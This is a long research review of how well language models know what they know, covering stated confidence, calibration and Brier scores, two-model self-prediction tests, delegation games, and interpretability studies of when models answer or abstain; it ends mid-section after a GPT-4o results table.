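Difficulty is hard to measure for most questions, so Michael and colleagues created a task in which they could calculate it. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

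The effect helps explain why the same model can seem underconfident in one study and overconfident in another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. But it must have been mostly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, because underconfidence alone can't produce an error of 0.46 when accuracy is 20.5%.

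Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores in ConfidenceBench, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Only the 50 book questions come close to a pure test of memory, so the ranking might differ on ordinary factual questions.

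Models in the study also used the confidence scale differently. Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures across the whole range, and its accuracy was higher when its stated confidence was higher. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Models from several families gave high confidence figures for wrong answers, and figures almost always close to zero when they said they did not know. A confidence figure from such a model adds little information beyond whether the model said it did not know.

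### Does thinking improve stated confidence?

Some thinking usually improves calibration, but more thinking doesn't reliably improve it further. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models trained to think at length with counterparts without that training. The models had around 32 billion parameters. Each answered questions from six datasets and placed its confidence in one of ten bands. The thinking models were better calibrated by every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

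Thinking models' stated confidence was also more reliable on factual questions, where thinking does little for accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B answered 71.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and R1-Distill-Qwen, a thinking model built on it, answered 72.7%. The thinking model's expected calibration error was much lower (0.042 against 0.129), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769). Thinking improved discrimination considerably for another pair, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1. On a second set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

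To find out where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the model's thinking at many points and had it give an answer and a confidence level each time. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, every time. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. Calibration improved steadily as the model thought, and worsened when the researchers removed steps such as exploring alternatives. Asking models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped much less.

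Mei and colleagues tested four thinking models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers, and that it rose further when the models thought for longer. This seems to conflict with the findings of Yoon and colleagues, but they compared thinking models with ones that had no such training, whereas Mei and colleagues compared short thinking with long thinking. The results can both be true if the first few alternatives a model considers are informative and later thinking mostly elaborates on the answer already chosen. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, which fits this explanation.

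A thinking model can also become more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b going from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, as it recalled or invented details that supported its first guess.

Doubt expressed in a model's thinking is not a reliable warning of a wrong answer either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 stretches of thinking from 15 models on six benchmarks. Training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements were often unrelated to whether the answer was right, and were sometimes associated with wrong answers.

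Mei and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in the first round of thinking and then give a new confidence figure for the same answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Hedging in words

Most people never ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so any doubt they see comes in phrases like "I think" or "probably". Those phrases are only weakly related to how consistently the model gives the same answer.

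Yona and colleagues proposed the usual measure in 2024. A second model breaks a reply into separate claims and rates how decisively the reply states each one, from 0 to 1. The researchers also ask the first model the same question repeatedly and calculate the share of its other replies that are consistent with the claim. The claim's score is 1 minus the gap between these two numbers. If a model states a birth year without hedging, but only 60% of its other replies agree with that year, the gap is 0.4 and the claim scores 0.6.

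A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that never hedges, as long as most of its answers were stable. The measure therefore averages the scores within each level of consistency and then weights every level equally. Under this method, a model that never hedges scores about 0.9 where 90% of its replies agree, about 0.1 where only 10% do, and 0.5 overall. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) interprets 0.5 as hedging unrelated to consistency and 1 as hedging that matches consistency perfectly.

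According to Yona and colleagues, the best models in 2026 typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a score of 0.7 is only two-fifths of the way from no relation to a perfect match.

A hedge also has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the model. *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to improve hedging by giving models a list of phrases with probabilities, including 92% for "almost certain", 75% for "we believe", 71% for "likely" and 21% for "unlikely". Such lists cover only a small part of ordinary language. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) criticises an earlier method of converting hedges into numbers because its developers validated it on only 18 phrases. The paper instead collects human ratings of a much wider range of expressions.

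*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence with readers' judgments of its accuracy. Participants saw the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's normal explanations, participants overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than its internal confidence did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

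The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At least part of the problem, then, was that the model's usual wording did not convey useful information about its reliability that its internal confidence contained.

### Which signal best separates right answers from wrong ones?

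No signal is best in every comparison, and many studies report calibration or Brier scores, which don't isolate how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Where AUROC, which measures this separation, is available, token probabilities can have a modest advantage. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probabilities did better than stated confidence only when they were measured after the prompt that had produced the answer.

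Repeated sampling is usually better calibrated than stated confidence, but it is biased upward because the most common answer in a small sample is partly common by luck. If a model is evenly split between two answers and we ask it ten times, the more frequent answer will make up about 62% of the replies on average, although its true rate is 50%. Wang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the answer from 25 replies and measuring its frequency in another 25. On SimpleQA, this gave GPT-5.4 an expected calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.52 for its stated confidence. Sampling had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

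Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for two of the three exceptions, on SimpleQA and PopQA. On SimpleQA, its most common answer made up 83.5% of its replies on average but was right only 48.2% of the time, so asking it again would have exposed few of its mistakes. Its stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.20, against 0.35 for the share of replies that agreed. Calibration error doesn't show which of the two would have been better at picking out the wrong answers.

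Probes do well when researchers have access to a model's internal activations and enough questions with known answers to train on. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on TriviaQA using Brier scores:

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

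The probe had the best score for every model. P(True) was better than stated confidence for Olmo but clearly worse for the other two, so the method that Kadavath and colleagues found promising in 2022 doesn't work equally well on every current model. On school maths problems, stated confidence beat P(True) for all three models and also beat the probe for gpt-oss-20b.

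## Is the model judging its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

Current tests suggest that the model is mostly judging the difficulty of the question. A model's activations contain some information about its own recall that another model's activations lack, but the advantage is small and appears reliably only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

A model may give a low P(IK) to a question about *To Serve and Protect* because it has detected a gap in its memory, or only because it has registered that the programme is obscure. An outside observer could judge the programme obscure without knowing anything about the model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their P(IK) training could teach a model to do either.

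Self-knowledge in the stronger sense requires what philosophers call privileged access, which means knowing your own states in a way that other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel in yourself but have to infer in others.

An accurate self-report does not prove that a model has privileged access to its own states. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan found that, after writing a sentence, a model could correctly identify its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the experiment with more prompts. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence often reported a high temperature even when the real one was low. The model that wrote a sentence was also no better at naming the temperature than a different model that read it, so both were apparently judging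 from the text.

### A test with two models

The natural control is a second model. Models A and B get the same evidence, such as a record of past results, and each predicts which questions A will answer correctly and which B will. If both have privileged access to their own knowledge, each should predict its own results better than the other model predicts them.

Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer the same 100 questions. Both get 50 easy ones right and 30 hard ones wrong. Each gets ten of the other 20 right, and whether A gets one of these right is unrelated to whether B does. A judge that uses only difficulty can predict the results on the 80 easy and hard questions, but has to guess on the other 20 and gets about ten of them right, for a total of about 90. A model that can predict exactly which questions it will get right would be correct about all 100 of its own results, but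 still only about 90 of the other model's.

| Correct predictions out of 100 | A predicts A | B predicts A | A predicts B | B predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge only difficulty | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Both judge only difficulty, and A is better at it | 90 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Each also knows what it knows | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

The test has to run in both directions because of cases like the second row. There, A predicts its own results better than B does, but only because A is the better judge, and A also predicts B's results better than B does. A high score alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since either model can predict 90% of its own results without any.

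Kadavath and colleagues ran two versions of this test in 2022, on a pair of models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training text. One model saw four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other saw one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After P(IK) training on trivia, the researchers took the test questions that only one of the models had answered correctly and averaged each model's P(IK):

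| Test questions | Model A's average | Model B's average |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer. If the models had judged only general difficulty, both would have given higher scores to the same set of questions. But the differences were only 5 to 7 points, and each model's average score was below 50% even on the questions it got right.

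In the second version, the researchers trained each model on A's results and, separately, on B's. Both models predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's results, the AUROC was 0.872 when B made the predictions and 0.846 when A did. B may have been better at judging questions in general. Averaging the two self-prediction advantages, zero for A and 0.026 for B, roughly cancels out any such difference and leaves a tiny advantage of about 0.013.

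### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied the test to what a model will answer rather than whether the answer will be right. They asked models to predict a property of their response to a prompt without first writing the response. For example, they might ask a model what the second character would be if it continued a given list of animals.

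In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both were then tested on new datasets. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

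The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had changed at least partly in line with its behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer and then identifies the requested property. That would explain why self-prediction failed for properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. Self-prediction also had no advantage when the task was to predict whether a challenge like "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

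Even if a model could predict its own answers perfectly, those predictions would not show which answers are correct. It might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without detecting that the answer is wrong.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection, that a model may predict itself better than a dissimilar model does simply because no other model resembles it as closely. They tested 21 open models, without special training, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English.

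The two measures were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25. More importantly, a model's answers matched the probabilities of a near-identical model about as well as they matched its own. Some of these near-identical models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

This objection weakens the case that Llama was inspecting its own states in the earlier experiment. Llama's advantage was still real, though, because GPT-4o could not learn to predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, even from thousands of examples.

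### Predicting one's own mistakes

A model can't predict whether its answer will be right just by simulating the answer, because correctness also depends on the world. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictor was given only the question, neither model was clearly better than the other at predicting its own results. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

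Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Accuracy could therefore hide a small advantage for a model predicting its own success. When the predictor also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' success, as in the second row of the invented table. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

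They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. This raised its AUROC by an average of 0.041 over training it only on the records of the model it had to predict. Its AUROC was also 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. A separate model with a good record of past results can therefore do better than the model itself, although Qwen3-8B also saw the answers and could compare them with what it knew.

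Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests on ordinary question sets can hide self-knowledge. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Accurate predictions of whether one model will be right are therefore mostly accurate for another too.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the invented example, this would raise the lead of a model with perfect self-knowledge from 10 points to 50. The model's own activations now gave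 better predictions on three sets of factual questions, but not on two sets of maths problems.

The advantage on factual questions was still small. When the comparison included a larger outside model, AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 higher with the model's own activations, averaged across layers. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the probe on B's activations has learned to treat signs that B can answer a question as signs that A can too, and on these questions the opposite is true. So there is good evidence that model-specific information exists, but little evidence that it would help on an ordinary mix of questions.

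The results for facts and maths probably differ because a maths problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem itself, whereas which obscure facts a model retains depends on its own training. The advantage on facts was absent in the earliest layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a memory.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tried to make that information usable in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own*. They trained ten open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models' stated confidence before training barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04), while the correlation for the probe's output after training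 was 0.73.

However, on topics far from the training data, confidence followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency depends on the model as well as the question, so tracking it is arguably a form of self-knowledge. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and on many such questions the trained confidence was far too high.

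### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model has to predict. A model has an advantage over an outsider in predicting its next few words, because it is about to compute them anyway, but it has no such advantage in predicting its general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. Predicting correctness on factual questions falls somewhere in between, because models differ in what they can recall, but many questions are hard for all of them.

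Training a model to predict its own answers also matters. Before such training, GPT-4o did so with 32.6% accuracy, barely better than always naming the most common answer, and Song and colleagues found that without it, models predicted themselves no better than other models did. But training does not always create an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

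Results also depend on how researchers ask for self-knowledge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and other models used those explanations to predict the first models' behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from models having access to their own thinking, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce thinking.

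### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model might have useful information about its own knowledge but not act on it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, tests this with two games inspired by research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) gives fuller results from the same games.

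In the Delegate Game, the model first answers a set of questions to establish which ones it gets right. Later it sees the same questions again, along with examples of a fictional teammate's results. It can answer each question or delegate it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that knows what it knows should tend to delegate the questions it got wrong before.

In the interim report, eight of 11 models were more accurate on the difficult science questions they chose to answer than on the whole set. On short factual questions, only two were. This was partly because some models delegated too much or too little, and partly because answers changed between the two sessions. The correlation between choosing to answer a question and having been right on it before avoids these problems. It is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when self-knowledge is perfect. It differed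 less between the types of question, and the highest value was 0.32.

Ackerman controlled for features such as a question's topic and length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty, to separate self-knowledge from difficulty. Many models' choices still correlated with their own earlier results, but never above 0.3. For models that provide token probabilities, uncertainty in the first session predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best case.

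The models also relied on outside cues, including their estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Together, these cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did. The cues were sometimes misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a team score higher than either member could have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. GPT-5's result may understate its self-knowledge, because it delegated far too rarely, as OpenAI's models nearly always did. Even a good result doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model may use cues of difficulty that the analysis left out.

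The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question again, but not the answer it gave. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and choose another.

Models sometimes change their answers even outside the game, so a control prompt that says only that the first answer was lost measures how often this happens. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the control prompt and 40% in the game, the increase is 20 percentage points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.25. The best models in Ackerman's paper scored about 0.5. Ackerman also checked whether models could have succeeded by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. None of these strategies explained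 the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of questions.

A model that does well at one game may not do well at the other. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of anticipating its answers but was unusually weak at deciding which questions to delegate.

### Judging knowledge without inspecting it

Even a clear self-advantage would not establish that a model examines its own memory. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) cites an earlier case study in which the mechanism for judging whether the model knew an entity seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved information about it. A model could therefore judge whether it knows something without inspecting the retrieval process.

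This is like checking a library's catalogue. With the catalogue, a librarian can better predict whether the library has a book than an outsider who knows only how rare it is. But the librarian has not checked the shelf, so the prediction will be wrong if a listed book is missing. Similarly, a model might recognise a person's name, judge that it knows their birthplace, and then fail to retrieve it. It could be wrong in such cases and still pass the two-model test on average.

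Lindsey interprets the self-prediction studies in much the same way. On this reading, models are better at modelling themselves because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but this does not require awareness of their own processing. Lindsey counts an accurate report as introspective awareness only if it depends on the internal state it describes and the model registered that state internally before reporting it, without inferring it from its own earlier output.

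To test for this, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models in similar tests often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed, so they may be detecting that something is unusual without recognising where it came from. These tests also don't measure whether a model knows if it can recall a fact.

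### Is a difficulty estimate enough?

A user who only wants to know which answers to check may not care whether a warning reflects self-knowledge. In the invented example, each model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong. A user who checks the 30 hard questions and the 20 in between will find all 40 errors and make only ten unnecessary checks, which perfect self-knowledge would avoid.

Xiao and colleagues' outside predictor also supports this view. With risk held at 5%, it allowed 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own token probabilities. A good outside predictor can be more useful than the model's own confidence for deciding when to check an answer.

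But the invented example assumes that the models never get an easy question wrong. If one of them got five of the 50 easy questions wrong, an estimate of difficulty would miss all five. These errors are particularly dangerous because the user is also likely to think the questions are easy and see no reason to check the answers. With an obscure question, the user can often tell without help that the answer is risky.

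Such errors can arise because two questions that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig but cannot name the band when given the venue. Asking the model again won't help if it gives the same wrong answer each time. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence was often too high in this situation.

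Difficulty estimates also fail on hard questions that a model can answer. If the model abstains on every question that looks obscure, it will withhold some correct answers. This would be a particular problem for a model with extra training in a specialist field, which may find questions easy that are hard for most models. An estimate of difficulty also can't help a user choose between two models, because it is the same for both. The user would need a record of each model's results, or a signal from inside each model.

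## What happens inside a model when it answers or declines?

A chat model may decline by default and answer only when something in the question, such as a familiar name, suppresses that default. This would explain a common error, in which the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact and makes up an answer. Models also answer many unanswerable questions even though their activations contain signs that no answer exists.

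Much of the evidence comes from steering. Each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that are strong when a particular concept is present. They then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running. If the reply changes, the feature influences the reply rather than just accompanying it.

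### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then looked for features that separated the two groups using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

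One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. The first responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the second to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. Even the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

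The researchers found these features in the base model, before post-training, but the same features also affected whether the chat version declined. They asked the smaller chat model, which has 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown names. It declined nearly all of them when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they altered the weights so that no part of the network could produce the feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, such as one about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

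These interventions were large, about twice the size of the activations they were added to. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. When the model retrieves a fact, attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, copy details from the name to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to names the model knew. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore retrieve less about it, as well as being more likely to decline.

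These features have less effect on what the model reports about its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question: whether it was sure it knew a given name. Steering the features shifted the answer only slightly in the expected direction. Without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### How a familiar name leads to an invention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how features influence one another between the question and the first word of the reply.

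The model was given a sentence to complete about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, it answered "pickleball", which was a guess, since no well-known athlete has that name. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which other features activate whenever the text is a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model therefore declines by default in a chat, and unfamiliar names reinforce this default.

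The model can answer only if something suppresses these features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed them, and the model replied "Basketball".

The mechanism can fail when a familiar name appears in a question the model can't answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Claude declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

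Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the strength of the known-name and known-answer features:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
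| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | An invention |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Weakened | Eventually declines |

In one test, strengthening the features for unfamiliar names failed to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The other changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose these examples because the method worked on them, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

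Even so, the recognition mechanism predicts that the model should be most likely to invent facts when asked for an obscure detail about a well-known person or thing. Recognizing a name is a reasonable guide to whether the model knows a famous player's sport, but a poor guide to whether it knows the title of a particular paper. This kind of mechanism need not be a form of introspection.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and harm

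The tendency to decline is not specific to ignorance. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares three reasons for declining: the question is ambiguous, it concerns something the model can't know, or the request is harmful. For each reason, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase. In one pair, the prompts asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. For each reason, they then subtracted the average activations for one side of 64 such pairs from the average for the other, which gave a direction associated with that reason.

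In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adding one of these directions in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no such effect. A direction computed from one reason for declining also changed how often the model declined for the other two, so the three directions share a component.

Developers who make a model admit ignorance more often might therefore also make it refuse more harmless requests, and making it more compliant might lead it to guess more. Adding the directions also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered, so steering made it more cautious but no better at choosing when to be cautious.

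### Early commitment and late correction

The studies of names leave open why a model answers when its activations already contain signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that settle the matter, using the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its reply:

margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token

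The abstaining tokens are 17 words that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token counts as answering. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning it gave the strongest answering token about 26 times the probability of the strongest abstaining one. The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the full reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer but went on to abstain.

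The researchers tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Only the first dataset, KUQ, is closed-book, and its unanswerable questions concern things that nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. In the other two, the unanswerable questions come with text that lacks the necessary information. The table averages the results over the ten models.

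| Dataset | Supplied context | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | None | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A passage that does not answer the question | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | Several documents, with a necessary one missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

AUROC here measures how well the margin separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. An AUROC of 0.81 means the margin separates them fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

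Nguyen and colleagues present this as a failure to act on signs of unanswerability, but the models also declined 29% of the questions that did have answers (last column). They therefore made two errors about equally often: answering unanswerable questions and declining answerable ones. In the closed-book dataset, some of these refusals may have been justified, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Making the models more cautious on all questions would have reduced the first error but increased the second.

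To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to selected attention heads and to MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process information at a single position. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. They counted components as important if their gates resisted the pressure. These made up 2.0% to 11.8% of all components, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers tested only 72 to 87 promising candidates per model, which limits how large the share could be, but testing up to four times as many in three of the models added almost nothing.

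The margin in favour of answering grew in a similar way over the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to abstain correctly or to answer wrongly. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop after that was too small to make the model abstain.

In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset treats this as an open research problem, but the model answered yes, with a margin of 7.94. A single MLP block in layer 19 of 28 contributed 8.27. Later blocks reduced the margin, including one in the last layer that contributed −2.73. Without the layer 19 block, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33, just enough for the model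 to abstain. The label "unanswerable" is debatable here, because many readers would consider "yes" a reasonable reply.

The researchers divide the components into those that promote commitment, which tend to appear earlier, and those that promote abstention. The evidence for two opposing groups is weaker than the evidence for the timing, because the gates depend on the difference between a component's effects on answerable and unanswerable questions, not on the direction of its effect. A component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones therefore counts as promoting abstention, although it favours answering in both cases. A component that favours abstention only on unanswerable questions would count as promoting commitment.

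That may be why removing the "commitment" components made the models answer more. Removal changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, and AUROC fell by 0.17 on average. Moderate amplification fit the names better, since strengthening the "commitment" components up to threefold made the models answer more and strengthening the "abstention" components made them abstain more. The "commitment" components therefore can't simply push the models toward answering, because the models answered more both when these components were removed and when they were strengthened.

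### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

A cautious model should abstain when it is unsure of an answer. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether low confidence causes models to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They converted 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple choice, with four options each, and first had the models answer without any way to abstain.

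They measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to the number of its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling on another 1,000 questions. The second was the confidence the model stated when a separate prompt showed it the question and its own answer and had it choose one of ten levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They took both measurements before giving the model an option to abstain, so that option could not have influenced either one.

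The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o's results changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option to abstain | 637 | 363 | – |
| With the option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

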